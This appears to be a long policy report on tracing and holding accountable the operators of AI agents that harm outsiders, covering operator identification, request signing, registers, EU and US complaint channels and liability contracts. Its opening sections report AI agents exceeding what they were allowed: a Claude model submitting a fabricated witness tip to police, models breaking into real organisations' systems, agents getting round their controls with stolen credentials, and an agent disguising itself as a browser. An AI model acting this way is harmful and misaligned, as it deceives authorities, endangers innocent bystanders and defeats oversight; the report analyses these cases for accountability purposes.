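On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m. according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It entered a false recollection of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The police were unaware that anything had happened. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not filling in forms.

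The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the tip ended up in a spam folder. Nothing in the tip's wording would have shown a detective that a machine wrote it. If it had got through, a man who lived near that street might have become a suspect, and neither he nor the police would have known that an AI had invented the witness.

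Anthropic found the tip in its own test records on 28 September and stopped the test. It alerted the police on 7 October and met them the next day, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. It says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Nine days isn't outrageous for working out what a model did, although a two-line warning on the first day would have been easy to send. The 72 days are harder to excuse, because the evidence was on Anthropic's own systems throughout.

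Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the false tip in their records once they knew what to look for. The public learned the department's name from the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, though the company says it notified each government agency.

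Anthropic's earlier incidents followed a similar course. On 23 July it began searching its test records, and within a day it found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' computer systems. Members of Congress pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest case had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after finding the cases. Two of them hadn't detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

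Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the first search missed and that turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Here the model developer was also the operator and had all the records in one place, but for months it had no reason to search them.

| | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face | Philadelphia |
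|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first? | Shambaugh, immediately | Hugging Face, within days | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| What showed that AI was involved? | The code, the profile, 59 hours of activity | Thousands of actions from short-lived environments | Nothing the police could see |
| Who identified the operator? | The operator, anonymously | OpenAI, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Anthropic |
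| How long after the event? | 6 days, and still no name | 7 to 9 days | 81 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic have reputations to protect, and regulators and politicians watch them closely. Most operators don't face that pressure, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have kept quiet without consequences. Cases in which the operator says nothing and the victim gives up are also less likely to become known. Self-reporting is therefore probably rarer than these three incidents suggest.

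### Following the records

If the operator had never written to him, Shambaugh would have had to start with the account. A site like GitHub normally has the email address someone used to sign up and the network addresses they logged in from. A network address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and anyone can use a public register to look up which company it belongs to. That company might be the operator's internet provider or a cloud host that rents out virtual machines.

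That company can identify the customer who was using the address only if it is given an exact time, because cloud hosts pass addresses from one customer to the next, sometimes within minutes. Internet providers often put many homes behind a single address, in which case they also need the connection's port number, which many websites don't record. The cloud host also has the customer's payment details, and the bank that issued the card will normally have checked the cardholder's name.

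A second way to trace the operator is through the model developer, whose logs may include the request that produced the harmful text, the account that sent it and how the customer paid. But if the agent used the model through a reseller, the developer may know only who the reseller is.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | How the trail can end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The site where the agent acted | E-mail address, login times, network addresses | Throwaway e-mail, someone else's login |
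| Network address | Internet provider or cloud host | The customer at that moment | A VPN, which hides the real address and may keep no logs |
| Cloud account | Cloud host | Who rented the machine, and when | False name |
| Model logs | Model developer | Instructions, replies, paying account | Deleted logs, a reseller, a self-hosted model |
| Payment | Bank or card company | A verified name and address | Stolen card, gift card, some cryptocurrencies |

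These companies are unlikely to give a customer's details to a stranger who asks. In the United States, a person who doesn't know whom to sue can file a case against "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the companies early. The first subpoena produces a network address, the second identifies a cloud customer, and the process continues until the person finds a name or can't afford to go on.

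Shambaugh would have had more trouble getting a subpoena, because many American courts protect anonymous speakers. Before they allow a subpoena in a defamation case, they want evidence that the claim is sound, and they usually expect someone to notify the speaker, who can then object. Shambaugh would have had to show that the post made false statements of fact, since harsh opinions aren't defamatory. It is unclear how much of this protection an operator deserves for a text he says he never read, but he could ask for it. The firm that receives millions of queries an hour would have an easier time, because its complaint is about traffic rather than speech.

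Police have stronger tools. American investigators can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, login times, network addresses and means of payment, and a warrant to get the content of messages. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store messages from giving the content to private litigants, even under a subpoena. It is uncertain whether a model developer's logs fall under the Act's categories, which were written for the e-mail services of the 1980s. A private claimant is therefore more likely to get the name of whoever paid than the instructions that person gave. She could then sue, but might still be unable to show whether the operator ordered the attack.

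In England, the Norwich Pharmacal order suits this chain well because every company in it has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, but the victim still has to get the orders one at a time. German courts can allow an online service to give a customer's details to someone harmed by certain kinds of criminal content. Since August 2026, criminal authorities in most EU countries have been able to directly order a provider in another member state to hand over data, normally within ten days. Victims can't use that procedure themselves, which is a good reason to report the matter to the police if it may be a crime.

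An outsider should write at once to every company she can name and ask it to keep its records, because some model developers delete customers' requests after about 30 days unless they have flagged them for abuse. If an ordinary customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip and somebody had noticed it on the 72nd day, the developer might have had no records left to search. The letter usually doesn't bind a company that isn't part of a lawsuit, but it takes little effort, and many companies would rather not be seen deleting evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain.

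### Signed requests

Much of this work is necessary only because software can misidentify itself. When a program visits a website, it sends a line of text, the "user agent", that describes it. An AI agent can send a user agent that identifies it as the Chrome browser, and the website can't determine from that line whether this is true.

Web Bot Auth would add a signature that is much harder to fake. It is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. The company behind the agent creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one on its own web domain. Each time the agent contacts a site, its software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the site's name, the time and an expiry time, and adds a pointer to the company's domain. The site fetches the public key from that domain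 and checks the signature. A copied signature wouldn't work on another site or after it had expired. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way.

The firm flooded with queries would know which company to write to if its log contained a signature, and wouldn't need to subpoena a cloud host. A signature from OpenAI, for example, would show that the request came through OpenAI's service, but only OpenAI could say which customer was using it.

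The three incidents suggest that signing requests would help only in some cases. If Anthropic's test had signed its requests and the police website had stored the signatures, the department could have traced the tip the same night, but only if someone had checked the spam folder. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had got round their controls and had no reason to sign anything. MJ Rathbun's operator could have used a key on a domain bought under a false name, and the signature would still have been valid.

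An unsigned request doesn't prove much either, since ordinary people's browsers don't sign theirs. Sites can press operators to sign by slowing or blocking unsigned automated traffic, but first they have to recognise it as automated.

### Does an agent have to say that it is one?

No general law, including the EU's AI Act, requires an agent to identify itself to a website. Amazon has been trying to enforce such a requirement for its own store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things for them.

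Amazon complained that Perplexity's agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer and should have the same access. It also suspected Amazon of a commercial motive, because an agent that goes straight to a product bypasses advertisements.

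In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary order barring the agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's shop. She reasoned that the agent had the customer's permission to enter but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. If her view prevails, a site could set conditions for entering its login area, including that agents identify themselves as agents, and enforce those conditions under hacking law, but there would still be no general duty to identify agents.

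Perplexity's fear is reasonable, because a shop that can recognise a competitor's agent can shut it out, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant. That is a reason to limit what shops may do with the information, but it doesn't justify an agent falsely identifying itself as Chrome.

The dispute also concerns the easier half of the problem, which is identifying the software. Amazon could see which customer was logged in. Shambaugh, by contrast, soon knew that he was dealing with an OpenClaw agent but never found out whose it was.

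### Identifiers and registers

Other proposals are meant to connect the agent to a person or company. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggested giving each running instance of a system, such as one agent working for one customer, an identifier that those who deal with it could use to look up information about it. Shambaugh wants rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to enforce them.

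An identifier is only as reliable as the check on who is behind it, so most such schemes need some form of registration. American drone rules are a useful model. Most drones must broadcast a number that anyone nearby can pick up with a phone, but only the aviation authority and the police can look up the owner. For agents, the cloud host or the model developer could verify a customer's identity when they open an account. The US Department of Commerce proposed a similar check in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies, though for national security reasons.

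In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. The paper is about how an organisation should identify its agents, limit what they can access, and log their actions so that nobody can later deny them. It builds on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act in a user's account without knowing the password.

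The concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations that can control them. This could help an outsider who already knows the operator, because a log that ties each action to one agent and one employee would be far better evidence than what the company's staff remember. But NIST's standards are voluntary, and someone whose booking an agent has just deleted can't use the agent's internal identity to find out who operates it.

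### What would registration cost?

A register can wrongly implicate innocent people, because keys and passwords are easy to steal even though signatures are hard to forge. OpenAI's agents used login credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users, so someone who followed the account records alone would first have reached people whose only involvement was leaving a password exposed. An investigator should therefore treat an identifier as a lead and check it against network addresses and payment records.

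Self-hosted models are a bigger gap. If the operator runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no model developer with logs and no cloud host to check his name. Shambaugh points out that the safety filters of commercial AI services can't stop what people run at home, and the same limit applies to registers. The agent still has to use the internet, so the operator's internet provider may have a record of the connection, but a VPN can hide even that. A determined attacker will get past any scheme that is likely to become law. Registration would mostly catch careless operators, who may well cause a large share of the trouble. MJ Rathbun's operator, who set up the agent as an experiment and told it not to ask him questions, fits that description, although he did take care to give it separate accounts.

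A register of everyone who runs an agent would also take away the anonymity of operators who harm no one. South Korea had a comparable rule from 2007 that made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year, partly because it saw no clear drop in illegal posts. An operator who sends out an agent to act on strangers has a weaker claim to secrecy than someone writing a comment. But a journalist may use an agent to gather documents, and a dissident may use one to publish. The register would expose them too, and governments would want access to it.

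A sensible compromise would require companies that host agents for others to check their customers' identities, keep the names themselves, and release them only under a court order. It should exempt people who run an agent at home for their own use, even though their agents would be harder to trace, because checking them would mean checking almost everyone with a computer.

Bystanders also don't always need to know who the operator is. They would need to know that to claim compensation, but they can get an agent stopped if they can reach someone able to shut it down. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the anonymous operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped. If every hosted agent had a contact address, and the host forwarded messages and suspended the agent when nobody answered, bystanders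 could get an agent stopped without a public register. Until agents have such an address, bystanders have to use whatever reporting form the platform, the cloud host or the model developer offers.

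## Where can an outsider complain?

Many offices and web forms accept complaints about AI, but most can do only part of what an outsider wants. A cloud company can suspend an agent without paying for the damage it caused, and a regulator can fine the employer while Nadia's application remains unread. It therefore makes sense to decide what result to seek before choosing where to complain.

| Where to complain | Stop the harm | Correct a decision | Compensation | Punishment |
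|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as Nadia's employer | Yes | Yes | If it agrees to pay | No |
| Vendor | Can repair its software | Only through the operator | If it agrees to pay | No |
| Model developer | Can cut off a customer | No | If it agrees to pay | Can close an account |
| Website or cloud host | Can remove a page or suspend a machine | No | If it agrees to pay | Can close an account |
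| Market surveillance authority | Can order changes or a withdrawal from the market | No | No | Fines |
| Data protection authority | Can ban a use of data | Can order corrections and answers | No | Fines |
| Equality body | Varies by country | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Sector ombudsman | Sometimes | Often | Often, up to a limit | No |
| US state attorney general | By suing | Rarely | Sometimes, for a group | Civil penalties |
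| Incident database | No | No | No | No |

### The operator and the vendor

Nadia should complain to the employer first, even if the fault lies in the vendor's software, because only the employer can have a recruiter open her application. Many employers have a data protection officer, who advises them on the GDPR and reports directly to top management. The privacy notice must give the officer's contact details, and it is better to send the complaint there than to the no-reply address on the rejection.

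Nadia's letter should ask for something the employer can still do, such as reading her CV before it fills the job, and set a date for an answer. EU law doesn't generally require private employers to run a complaints procedure for rejected applicants, so she should also cite her GDPR rights, which give the employer a deadline to respond.

Sending the vendor a copy is worthwhile. The vendor will probably refer her back to its customer, but it won't be able to claim it wasn't told about the missing diploma, and it may keep the logs.

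### Reporting forms at AI and cloud companies

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all accepted reports from people who weren't their customers. They wanted rather different information:

| Company | Main channels in 2025 | What a report needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content report form, privacy portal | The content; for personal data, the prompts that bring it up |
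| Anthropic | E-mail address for harmful output | No fixed list, so a copy of the output and its source |
| Google | Legal removal form, cloud abuse form | Exact web or network address, and the reason |
| Microsoft | Abuse portal, which also covers its cloud | Web or network address, time, evidence |
| AWS | Abuse form and e-mail address | Network address, time with time zone, logs |

None of these channels came with a deadline for a decision or an offer to identify the customer responsible. AWS had the clearest procedure. It forwarded reports to the customer whose machine was involved, expected a reply within 24 hours, and warned that it might suspend the account if none came.

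That procedure suits the firm that receives millions of automated queries an hour, because its traffic log already contains the network addresses and times. The cloud host can pass a message to the operator without revealing a name.

The forms are a poor fit for Nadia. A model developer could look up the request that scored her CV if it had the vendor's account or the request number its system returns with each reply. Nadia has neither, and the logs may be gone after a month. The employer would have to ask the vendor, which would have to ask the developer.

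A model developer still has some power over the vendor, which has to accept its usage policy. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 banned automating high-stakes decisions in employment and several other areas without human review. Leaving the folder of rejected applications unread looks like a breach, and OpenAI could cut off the vendor's access. Anthropic's policy also required human review for CV screening, but from September 2025 the requirement applied only to products that serve consumers directly, which probably excludes a tool for employers. Cutting off the vendor might protect later applicants until the vendor found another model, but it wouldn't reopen Nadia's application.

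Hosting companies in the EU have to answer some complaints. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The service must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay, and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. The duty covers web hosts as well as social networks. It applies to material someone has stored on the service, such as a defamatory page, so it wouldn't help with a flood of queries.

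### A complaint under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or company complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on the market follow the rules. The complainant needs "grounds to consider" that someone has broken the act. She doesn't have to be a customer or show that the system harmed her, so a journalist or a trade union can complain too.

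A person who complains gets very little in return. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority* requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. It doesn't oblige the authority to investigate, reply by a certain date or decide what should happen to the complainant. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes individual complaints as essential to effective enforcement, which is a fair account of their purpose, since they give the authority information and leave it to decide what to do.

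The European Commission's *Recital 170* justifies this on the grounds that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whom AI systems harm. This is partly true, since Nadia can use data protection and equality law, which Article 85 leaves available. But a person who comes across an unlabelled deepfake of somebody else may have only the AI Act to rely on. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a right to take an inactive authority to court, but the final act left it out. The GDPR does let complainants sue a data protection authority that doesn't handle their complaint or tells them nothing about it for three months.

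A complaint also has to concern a rule that already applies. The duties for hiring software start only in December 2027, so Nadia would struggle to name a breach in the scoring of her CV. An applicant would have a stronger complaint today if software had inferred emotions from their face in a video interview. The act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment.

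Outsiders have even less standing against the model developer. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and under Article 89 only downstream providers, such as Nadia's vendor, have a formal right to complain about them. Anyone can still write to the office. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so it can act without a complaint from a customer.

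### Is there an authority to complain to?

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes over which body should get which powers, slow legislation and political upheaval. In March 2026, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. In April, the list still had eight, three of which were awaiting a final national decision.

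The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act, checked national laws as well and found a slightly better figure. As of 17 June, nine countries had designated their authorities, 12 had partly done so or had a proposal pending, and six had designated none. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, bringing the total to ten.

Denmark may not belong in that total. The institute counts it because of a 2025 law, which probably covers only some of the act's rules. But the Danish ministry for digital affairs said in August that it was still working on naming the supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Confederation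 of Danish Industry was also unhappy, because companies can't wait for parliament to pass a bill before they comply.

The best available estimate for the summer of 2026 is that about ten countries have an office with the legal power to deal with a complaint about an AI system. Some sources give larger figures. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 countries, but it assigns a central body to Austria, which had not appointed one as of June. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* seems to count existing regulators of many kinds of products.

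All 27 EU countries have named authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection and equality bodies. The AI Act will let these bodies demand documents about high-risk systems and ask a market surveillance authority to test a system. Most of the documents they would want don't have to exist until December 2027, so for now these bodies must rely on their older powers.

### Regulators that existed before the AI Act

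Those older powers are more useful to Nadia. A data protection authority can order the employer to answer her access request, complete her record or stop using the score. It can also impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She can complain to the authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach happened. An authority can't award her damages, though, and the CJEU held in 2024 that it doesn't have to impose a fine or another corrective measure every time it finds a breach.

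Equality bodies deal with discrimination. Some give advice and help with court cases, while others issue opinions or binding decisions. In 2022 the student Robin Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about the exam-monitoring software at her university, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. She believed the software had trouble detecting her face because she is Black. The institute found enough signs of discrimination to require the university to prove that it had not discriminated. A year later the institute accepted the university's evidence about the software but faulted how the university had handled her complaint. Pocornie had not bought or chosen the software, and she could complain against the university without first showing what was wrong with the vendor's product.

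Ombudsmen exist mainly in sectors such as banking, insurance and travel. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can award several hundred thousand pounds, and its decision binds the company if the complainant accepts it. It takes complaints from potential customers, so someone refused a loan by a lender's software may qualify. Rejected job applicants usually have no such ombudsman. Consumer agencies tend to use complaints to find patterns, and many don't settle individual disputes.

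In the United States, a complaint to a state attorney general may lead to an investigation, but the attorney general represents the state and won't act as the complainant's lawyer. Some offices will forward the complaint to the company and ask for a response. The Federal Trade Commission puts reports in a database for investigators but doesn't resolve individual reports.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles job discrimination. To sue under federal law, most applicants must first file a charge with it within 180 or 300 days. In September 2025, the agency decided to close charges based only on disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking rule hurts one group more than others. Complaints about hiring software often rest on that theory. Applicants can still sue afterwards, but without the agency's investigation.

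### Reporting an incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread breaches and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory score could qualify. Like the right to an explanation, this duty will have little practical effect on hiring software before December 2027.

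Nadia can't file an Article 73 report, but she could prompt one. If she tells the vendor in writing that its software drops qualifications from the CVs of one ethnic group, and attaches examples, the vendor will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. An authority that receives a report must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but no one is required to inform Nadia.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel where both developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents." The office must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. A report should give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, though an outsider will often know only the date and what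 happened.

The threshold is also far above most of the harms described so far. Three of the four categories involve death, physical injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion might come close to this fourth category, but neither the attack on Shambaugh nor the false tip in Philadelphia would qualify under any of the four.

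The AI Incident Database, which reprinted Shambaugh's posts, accepts submissions from anyone, normally with a link to a published report. Nadia would therefore need somebody to publish her story first. Editors check submissions before they appear. A person who submits an incident gets only a public entry that journalists, researchers and other victims can find.

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for describing AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, such as the kind of harm and who suffered it, so that governments can compare reports. The framework doesn't create an office to handle complaints, but a bystander could use its criteria to write a clear account.

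### One address or several?

Most outsiders don't know which regulator is responsible, because they don't know what kind of system harmed them. The AI Act gives them a right to complain to the "relevant" authority, but no right to have their complaint forwarded if they send it to the wrong one. Countries with several authorities must name a single contact point for the public, though *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* notes that the act doesn't define what contact points have to do.

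Germany's implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), fills this gap. Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. If another market surveillance authority is responsible, the agency must forward the complaint and tell the complainant where it went. Other authorities must send the agency any complaint outside their remit. They must also send it a copy of each complaint they keep, which should help it notice when several people report the same product.

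The German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2025), asked that complainants be able to keep using the agency's portal after a complaint is transferred, and warned of "ping-pong" between authorities. Blinn (2026) repeated the request to the German parliament in March. Parliament required a complaints system that is easy to find and use but did not adopt this proposal, so after a transfer complainants have to deal with the new authority themselves. The law also sets no deadline for forwarding complaints.

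A single contact point for complainants wouldn't have been hard to add. When a data protection complaint goes to an authority in another EU country, the office that first received it generally stays in touch with the complainant. German law on digital services also provides one contact point throughout the process.

Nadia's complaint would stay with the Bundesnetzagentur, because the law puts it in charge of most AI systems used in employment. A complaint about a bank's credit score would go to the financial regulator BaFin, and one about a newspaper's AI-generated pictures to an authority under state law. If the complaint concerns a federal tax office's software, the Bundesnetzagentur may enforce the act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two can't agree in time, the case passes to the ministry. A complainant might reasonably doubt that this arrangement is independent, because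 the ministry is also responsible for the tax office.

The penalties are uneven too. In Germany, an employer risks a fine of up to €50,000 for refusing the explanation required by Article 86, but up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act for failing to tell applicants about the system. German public bodies do not face either fine.

Ireland has spread the work across 15 existing bodies, and a minister is the contact point until a new national AI office takes over. Cabas Arráiz finds some version of this distributed model in two-thirds of the countries mapped, but classes Germany as centralised. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls the German model "hybrid", since specialists keep the sectors they know. The agency's description better matches how complaints are handled.

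There is a strong case for letting specialists decide complaints. A financial regulator already inspects banks and understands credit scoring, while a general AI office would need years to learn as much about lending, medicine and schools. But the complainant shouldn't have to work out which regulator handles her case. One office can receive every complaint, pass it to a specialist and remain responsible for telling her what happened, though this adds a step and some forwarding mistakes. Germany has built most of this system, but it still lacks the part a complainant would notice.

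In September 2026, Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* reported a more ambitious call to merge enforcement into a single EU agency. The agency could deal with large companies that operate across the EU, and complainants would not have to wait for their own governments to act. It seems less suitable for a dispute with a local employer, since somebody would still have to examine the particular vacancy in the local language.

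### If an unknown agent caused the harm

Suppose an AI agent publishes a page that falsely accuses the owner of a bicycle shop in Lyon of selling stolen bikes, and she doesn't know who runs the agent. She should complain first to the website that hosts the page, because it can remove the page without identifying the agent's operator.

Under the Digital Services Act, her notice should contain the exact web address, the reasons the page is illegal, her name and e-mail address, and a statement that she believes the notice is accurate. She should attach dated screenshots and proof that the accusation is false, such as purchase records for the bikes. She doesn't need evidence that an agent wrote the page to get it removed, but such evidence may help if the site has rules on automated accounts. GitHub's terms, for example, make a human responsible for what such an account does.

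In the same message she should ask the site to keep the account's login records. If the site doesn't answer, she can look up its hosting company in a public register and send that company the same notice. She can also complain to France's coordinator for digital services that the host has broken its duties. If the page includes a threat, or the agent has broken into her accounts, she should go to the police as well.

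She should complain to the model developer last, because she would have to guess which developer it was. A report could still be worthwhile if a watermark or the agent's own posts point to a particular model. She should attach the full text so the developer can search for it in its logs.

Where to complain depends on the harm. A passenger whose trip was cancelled by an AI agent should call the airline, which can restore the booking while seats remain. A firm flooded with queries should write to the cloud host that owns the network addresses the queries came from and attach a short log extract that states the time zone.

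### If software rejected an applicant

Nadia's first letter goes to the employer's personnel department and data protection officer. She should attach the job advertisement, the CV as she uploaded it, the rejection with its date and time, a screenshot of the application page showing its web address, and her diploma. The letter can combine her complaint with the GDPR access request.

If the month passes without a proper answer, she can complain to the data protection authority and attach the letter and any reply. A page with the dates, the missing answer and the order she wants from the authority would be enough. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that complaints to Ireland's authority have surged as people use AI to write them, and that the commissioners want people to "submit something short and to the point".

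An equality body is the better choice if something suggests discrimination, such as an explanation that mentions a career break she took to look after a child. She can approach both, because they apply different laws. She also has to watch the time limits for claims, because a complaint to a regulator usually doesn't stop them from running. Germany's equal-treatment act of 2006 gave rejected applicants only two months to demand compensation from the employer.

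Once the rules for hiring software apply, she can also complain to the market surveillance authority and include a copy of any refusal to explain the decision. The authority might make the vendor fix the extraction software for everyone. None of these regulators is likely to finish before the employer fills the job, so her best chance of getting a recruiter to read her CV is the first letter. If the employer agrees and asks the vendor to run the corrected CV again, whether the vendor helps may depend on its contract with the employer.

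## How do contracts divide the liability?

Nadia will probably never see the contract between her employer and the vendor, or the one between the vendor and the model developer. If she wins compensation, these contracts decide which company ultimately bears the loss. They also affect her before then, because they determine what help the employer can demand from the vendor and how much each company stands to lose by admitting a mistake.

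### Can outsiders use these contracts?

A contract usually binds and gives rights to only the companies that agreed to it. If the vendor promises the employer that its software won't discriminate and then breaks the promise, the employer can sue for breach of contract, but Nadia can't. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers expressly rules out claims by third parties.

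The same rule also helps Nadia. If the vendor and the employer agree to limit the vendor's liability, their agreement doesn't reduce what either owes her under discrimination or data protection law, because she never accepted it.

Outsiders can sometimes rely on a contract. Companies can deliberately give them rights, as AWS's service terms do by letting Microsoft enforce a clause about Microsoft's software against AWS's customers. Since 1999, English law has let outsiders enforce a term that the parties meant to benefit them, but companies usually opt out. German courts sometimes extend a contract's protection to people close to one of the parties, such as a tenant's family, but a job applicant would struggle to qualify.

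The most useful exception for Nadia is in the EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad. If the vendor uses them to send her CV to a company outside Europe, she can ask for a copy, enforce many of the clauses herself and claim compensation if that company breaks them. But the clauses protect only her data, so they wouldn't help if everyone handled her CV properly but the score was bad.

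### Warranties, caps and excluded losses

Model developers and cloud companies give few warranties, which are promises about the product. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, customers get the model and its output "as is", with no promise of accuracy. AWS (2026) offers its cloud services on the same basis in its customer agreement of 1 June. OpenAI's 2025 agreement does promise that the service will work as its documentation describes, but not that its answers will be right. If the model unfairly marks Nadia down for a gap in her education, the vendor may have no broken promise to sue over.

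If the vendor does have a claim, a liability cap limits what it can recover. All three companies set the cap at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and AWS counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss. Suppose Nadia's vendor pays the model developer three cents per CV and scores 500,000 CVs a year. The cap is then €15,000, however many applicants the model's fault harmed.

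OpenAI's agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs those terms for most customers outside Europe, and it doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026, but the new version keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page on a site that tracks such documents.

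The terms also exclude some kinds of loss altogether, such as lost profits and other "indirect" or "consequential" losses. If the employer drops the vendor after a scandal, the vendor can't recover the lost business from the model developer. It is less clear whether money that a company has to pay an outsider counts as an indirect loss, so careful buyers list such payments in the contract as recoverable. The exclusion in OpenAI's 2025 agreement doesn't protect a customer that uses the service unlawfully or in a way that violates other people's rights. A vendor whose software discriminates could therefore owe OpenAI for indirect losses.

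### Who covers claims by outsiders?

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses when a third party makes a claim. The indemnities AI companies give their customers cover intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's claim that a model's answer copied a book. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend this to the model's output but list six exclusions. One applies if the customer ignored the safety features, and another if it combined the output with somebody else's product. AWS lists the AI services whose output it covers, and added three in August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). An illustrator whose work a model copied may benefit, because a large company has promised to cover the losses of the business she sues. Nadia's complaint is about discrimination, which none of these indemnities covers.

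Customers give broader indemnities in return. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover claims related to any product it builds on the model. If Nadia sued OpenAI over the vendor's hiring software, the vendor might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. AWS's customers must cover claims about any use of its services. Anthropic asks for less. Its customers must cover claims about the data they submit or about use that breaks its rules, except to the extent that Anthropic itself broke the law.

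| | Anthropic | OpenAI, 2025 | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | Works as documented | None |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service concerned |
| Outsiders' claims the company covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Its data, or use against the rules | Its product, its data, or use against the rules | Any use of the services |
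| Cap on these indemnities | No | No | No |

The last row matters most to a small vendor. A model developer that harms the vendor usually owes it no more than a year's fees, but if an outsider sues the developer over the vendor's product, the vendor may owe the developer an unlimited sum.

To be covered by an indemnity, a company must report the claim promptly, cooperate, and let the company that gave the indemnity run the defence. Anthropic can refuse to pay if a late report seriously weakens its defence. Similar conditions in the contract between Nadia's employer and the vendor could make the employer less helpful to her. If a personnel manager apologised and offered her €5,000, the employer might lose the vendor's cover for settling without its consent. Nadia sends the vendor a copy of her first letter, so it at least hears of the claim promptly.

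### Restrictions on use

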